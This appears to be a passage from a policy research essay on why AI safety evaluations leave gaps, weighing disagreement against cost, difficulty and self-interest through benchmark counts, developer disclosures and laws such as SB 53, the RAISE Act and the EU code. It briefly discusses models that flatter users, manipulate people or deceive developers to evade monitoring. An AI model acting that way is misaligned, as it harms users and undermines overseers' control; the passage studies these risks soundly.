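The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has to act on a record. Cattell and colleagues leave it to developers to implement their process, and assume that developers would want to know about flaws. The Allen Institute had volunteered its model, and its staff helped to judge the reports. A less willing company could ignore the panel. Longpre and colleagues don't offer FLARE-AI as a way to file reports with regulators, although some organizations that receive its reports may pass them on.

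A record can be useful even if the developer does nothing. A school choosing a chatbot could use it to check how the chatbot behaves. Researchers could run the same test on the next version, so outsiders could see whether the model was becoming more agreeable even if the developer still denied that it was too agreeable.

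## Is disagreement the cause, or do cost, difficulty and self-interest explain the gaps?

For many flaws, a record would have no rate because nobody has published a test. For example, a chatbot might answer medical questions in English but refuse them in Swahili. Its developer might have no figures on this because the staff don't agree that the gap is a defect. They may also not know how to test for it, since the same question can sound more alarming in one language than in another. If they do know how, they may not want to pay for doctors who speak Swahili, or they may prefer not to find out because they expect an embarrassing result.

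Each reason leaves the same blank in the record, but they predict different things elsewhere:

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Disagreement | Tests appear once people settle on a standard, even if the method and the price stay the same |
| Difficulty | Well-funded outsiders with nothing to lose can't produce a good test either |
| Cost | Rich developers test more than poor ones, and tests spread as they get cheaper |
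| Self-interest | Outsiders test what developers leave out, and developers go quiet when a subject becomes awkward |

Self-interest is easy to mistake for disagreement, because a company that stands to lose from an evaluation result also has a motive to argue that the behavior is fine.

### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers published when they released 186 models, plus 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They checked for information on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored the detail on each subject from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly).

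Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that difference is probably built in, because the team found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects. The changes over time are more informative. These averages for developers' reports are calculated from the study's quarterly figures:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
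| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bias | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Data and moderation labor | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Developers knew how to report environmental impact in 2022, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the later fall in reporting. The mix of developers changed over these years, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. In one of their ten interviews, a developer's representative called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that evaluations are often run only if they help the product or the business, or "if regulation forces us". They also said their company played down bias because of the political climate.

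Self-interest can also lead to testing. Sensitive content was the most consistently covered subject, which interviewees attributed partly to companies' fear for their reputations. This coverage fits poorly with the idea that disagreement causes the gaps, because cultures differ a lot over what is offensive. One interviewee thought sensitive content was fairly easy to measure once the tester had picked a culture, which suggests that testers can work around a dispute about standards by choosing one standard.

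Labor looks more like a mixture of causes. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered it, and outsiders hardly covered it. Outsiders can't count a company's moderators or learn what it pays them unless the company tells them. So when outsiders also don't cover a subject, that doesn't prove it's inherently hard to measure.

The study covers what companies report, so it can't distinguish a company that never ran a test from one that ran it and kept the result private.

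### Are the thinly tested behaviors the disputed ones?

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted test questions instead of reports. They had an AI model sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table below gives some of their counts. Its last column is a rough judgment added here for comparison.

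| What the questions test | Questions | Do people dispute that it's a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Making up falsehoods | 104,640 | Hardly |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | They often dispute what counts as bias |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | Often, for persuasion |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | Hardly |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | Hardly |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | Hardly |

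More questions cover persuasion and bias than weapons and evading oversight, the opposite of what we'd expect if disagreement kept behaviors out of tests. Hardly anyone thinks it's fine for a model to hide its actions from the people supervising it, yet none of these questions tests for that.

The zero is less alarming than it looks. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers often cite, plus one newer one, and about 59% of the questions come from MMLU, a test built from academic and professional exams that wasn't designed to catch a scheming model. The six benchmarks also leave out SecureBio, a biology test that, according to their survey of developers' documents, both OpenAI and Anthropic used. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialized and often confidential tests. Their better-supported point is that the famous public benchmarks can't show that a company has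 met its legal duties.

Only 642 of those 171,846 questions, or about 0.4%, test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly. Their count of questions that bear on "harmful manipulation" is far higher, at 88.2%, which would make it easily the best-tested of the EU's four main risks. The count is that high because they include questions about falsehoods and bias, which can both contribute to manipulation. Even a multiple-choice question about chemistry can be included, because a wrong answer counts as a made-up falsehood.

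Later surveys with other samples reached different results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates the coverage of risks from autonomy and loss of control as moderate to high. It examined benchmarks for agents, so its rating isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. People already agreed in 2025 that these risks were serious, so new agreement is unlikely to explain the tests. The spread of AI agents, which gave testers something to test, seems a more likely reason.

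Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only known risks with preset triggers, typically fixed lists of jailbreaks or templates that swap one demographic group for another. Only two looked for failures nobody had anticipated. Yu and colleagues observe that test writers mostly choose prompts that are easy to measure. This supports difficulty and cost over disagreement as the explanation for the gaps. People still argue about whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, but benchmarks test for them anyway, and a fixed list is cheap to run and easy to score.

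Disagreement may affect who does the testing more than whether anyone does. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists jailbreaking and sycophancy among the risks studied by the AI safety community. It lists bias in automated decisions, emotional over-reliance on AI and the abuse of crowdworkers among those studied by the AI ethics community. The two communities share some concerns, but one can give a behavior plenty of attention while the other largely ignores it.

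### Research that somebody wants and nobody funds

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that people outside the main institutions think is worth doing but that the institutions leave unfunded or unfinished. For example, a content moderator might want to know how moderation affects people's health but have no laboratory and no access to the company's records. Hess, in *Undone Science*, connects such research to social movements, whose members often identify what is missing. *Undone science and social movements* describes how shifts in funding between fields change what people know and what they remain ignorant of.

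The cost explanation leaves out who has the money. Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. The same sum would pay for many hours of work by Swahili-speaking doctors, so a missing Swahili test may reflect who sets the budget more than what the test costs. A developer's staff may hear more from security researchers than from patients in Tanzania, so the test could be missing without anyone hiding anything.

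The idea's weakness is that anyone can call a missing test "undone" after the fact. To check it fairly, a researcher would have to list requests for tests as people make them, note how much power each group has, and wait to see which requests are met. The attorneys general who asked AI companies to count complaints about sycophancy, for example, can sue. If users without such power had their requests met as often as groups with it, for tests of similar cost and difficulty, the theory would be wrong about AI testing. It would also fail for any behavior where sympathetic researchers got the money and data but still couldn't build a good enough test.

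Sycophancy fits the theory badly in one respect. Researchers were testing for it well before flattery by AI became a public scandal, so no movement had to demand the tests.

### What the law counts

Lawmakers can write a definition without waiting for people to agree, and companies must then assess or report whatever it covers.

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

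- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess these risks and summarize the results for each new model. They choose their own thresholds.

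New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU's code is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that following it creates a presumption that a company has met the corresponding duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, they must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

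| Behavior | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Outside | Not one of the four risks; could count as another risk to health |
| Jailbreaks | Inside only if they could lead to a listed catastrophe | Inside, as part of testing for systemic risks |
| Persuasion | Outside, unless it is part of something like a huge fraud that a model commits unsupervised | Inside, if it amounts to harmful manipulation |
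| Refusal gaps | Outside | Not one of the four risks; discriminatory bias is a tendency to consider |

The EU's rules cover jailbreaks partly because Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires developers to attack their own models to find systemic risks.

Sycophancy might not qualify as one of the EU's other risks. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, such a risk has to be specific to models with high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and spread at scale. Sycophancy spreads easily at scale, but small, weak models also flatter people, sometimes more than the best models do, so a company could argue that sycophancy isn't specific to advanced AI.

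If a chatbot praises someone for stopping their medication and the person dies, this wouldn't ordinarily be a "critical safety incident" under either state's definition, because the model did nothing on the list and nobody lost control of it. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer may have to report it even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. These laws therefore explicitly name evading oversight, which the six benchmarks had no questions about.

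California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has happened. Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will get only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A developer can therefore meet the reporting requirements without creating an entry in any public register.

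SB 53 also requires developers to list the languages each model supports, but not to report how well the model works in them. A developer could list Swahili without disclosing the model's refusals in that language.

#### Harmful manipulation in the EU

The EU finalized its code in July 2025, after OpenAI decided to drop persuasion from its main safety framework and before Google decided to add manipulation to its own. Experts disagreed about the risk, but the code still required signatories to address it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior or beliefs", aimed at large populations or people making high-stakes decisions. That would cover a model that runs a campaign to mislead voters, but probably not a chatbot that flatters one user.

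The definition settles whether to assess manipulation but not how. The code, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), requires companies to run model evaluations for each risk they identify and send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the results of lighter tests can determine whether a company needs more extensive ones. This keeps costs down but makes further testing depend heavily on the lighter tests.

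Manipulation is hard to test even when its definition is fixed. Emmerson and colleagues sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the code's four risks, then rewrote them or placed them in simulated work settings. A human rater checked a sample of the new versions and judged that about 83% still tested the same harm. The rate was lowest for manipulation. Changing a few words can turn a manipulative request into an ordinary one, which is less likely with a request for nerve gas.

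Developers can test whether models manipulate people in harmful ways. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes Google's studies of this with thousands of participants. Few smaller developers could afford that many, so cost may now be a bigger obstacle for them than difficulty.

The AI Office also seems interested in evidence other than tests. At a July 2026 meeting with companies that had signed the code, it discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how people use models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. OpenAI already prefers to rely mainly on monitoring for manipulation, so it may be able to satisfy the EU without a test like Google's.

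### Telling the explanations apart

The most useful cases are those where a company starts or stops a test while the method and cost stay about the same. OpenAI stopped publishing persuasion scores weeks after running two working tests, so neither difficulty nor cost is a good explanation. It added a sycophancy test after the GPT-4o episode, although public tests had existed for years and its own rules already discouraged flattery. Agreement that sycophancy was a flaw hadn't changed much, but not testing for it had become more embarrassing. The political bias tests that followed the president's order are a weaker case, because Anthropic had also made its test cheaper by automating the grading.

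Either disagreement or self-interest could still explain the persuasion case. OpenAI had doubted its two persuasion tests before it dropped the category, which suggests sincere disagreement, but its newest model had also just set the company's record on both. Disagreement would look more likely if internal documents showed staff arguing against the category when scores were low, and self-interest would if they showed that OpenAI kept running the tests privately but stopped publishing the results.

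The EU's timetable offers another way to separate them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. In the first year, companies had an official definition but faced no penalty from the Commission. Here is how a researcher could use that, with invented numbers for ten developers:

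| Developers that test for | Manipulation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, before the duties | 2 | 3 |
| July 2026, duties without enforcement | 6 | 4 |
| July 2027, duties with enforcement | 7 | 5 |

Sycophancy serves as the comparison because the code doesn't name it. In the first year, four more developers test for manipulation and one more tests for sycophancy, so the new duty might account for three of the four. In the second year, each count rises by one, so enforcement has no visible effect. That pattern would favor disagreement as the explanation, because a definition was enough to start the tests without enforcement. If the number of developers testing for manipulation had stayed at two until enforcement began and then jumped, self-interest would be the better explanation.

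Real data would be harder to interpret, because companies prepare for penalties before they take effect and the cost of testing may fall at different rates for the two behaviors. Google added its manipulation threshold seven weeks after the duties began, and Google DeepMind (2026) reported by March, months before enforcement, that it had tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation. But its researchers were building on a 2024 classification of manipulation, so some of that work would probably have happened without the code.

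Comparing one company's reports on the same model would avoid some of these problems. A developer may have to assess manipulation for the EU but can leave it out of its California report. If it leaves it out, the difficulty or cost of the test can't be the reason, because the developer has already run it.
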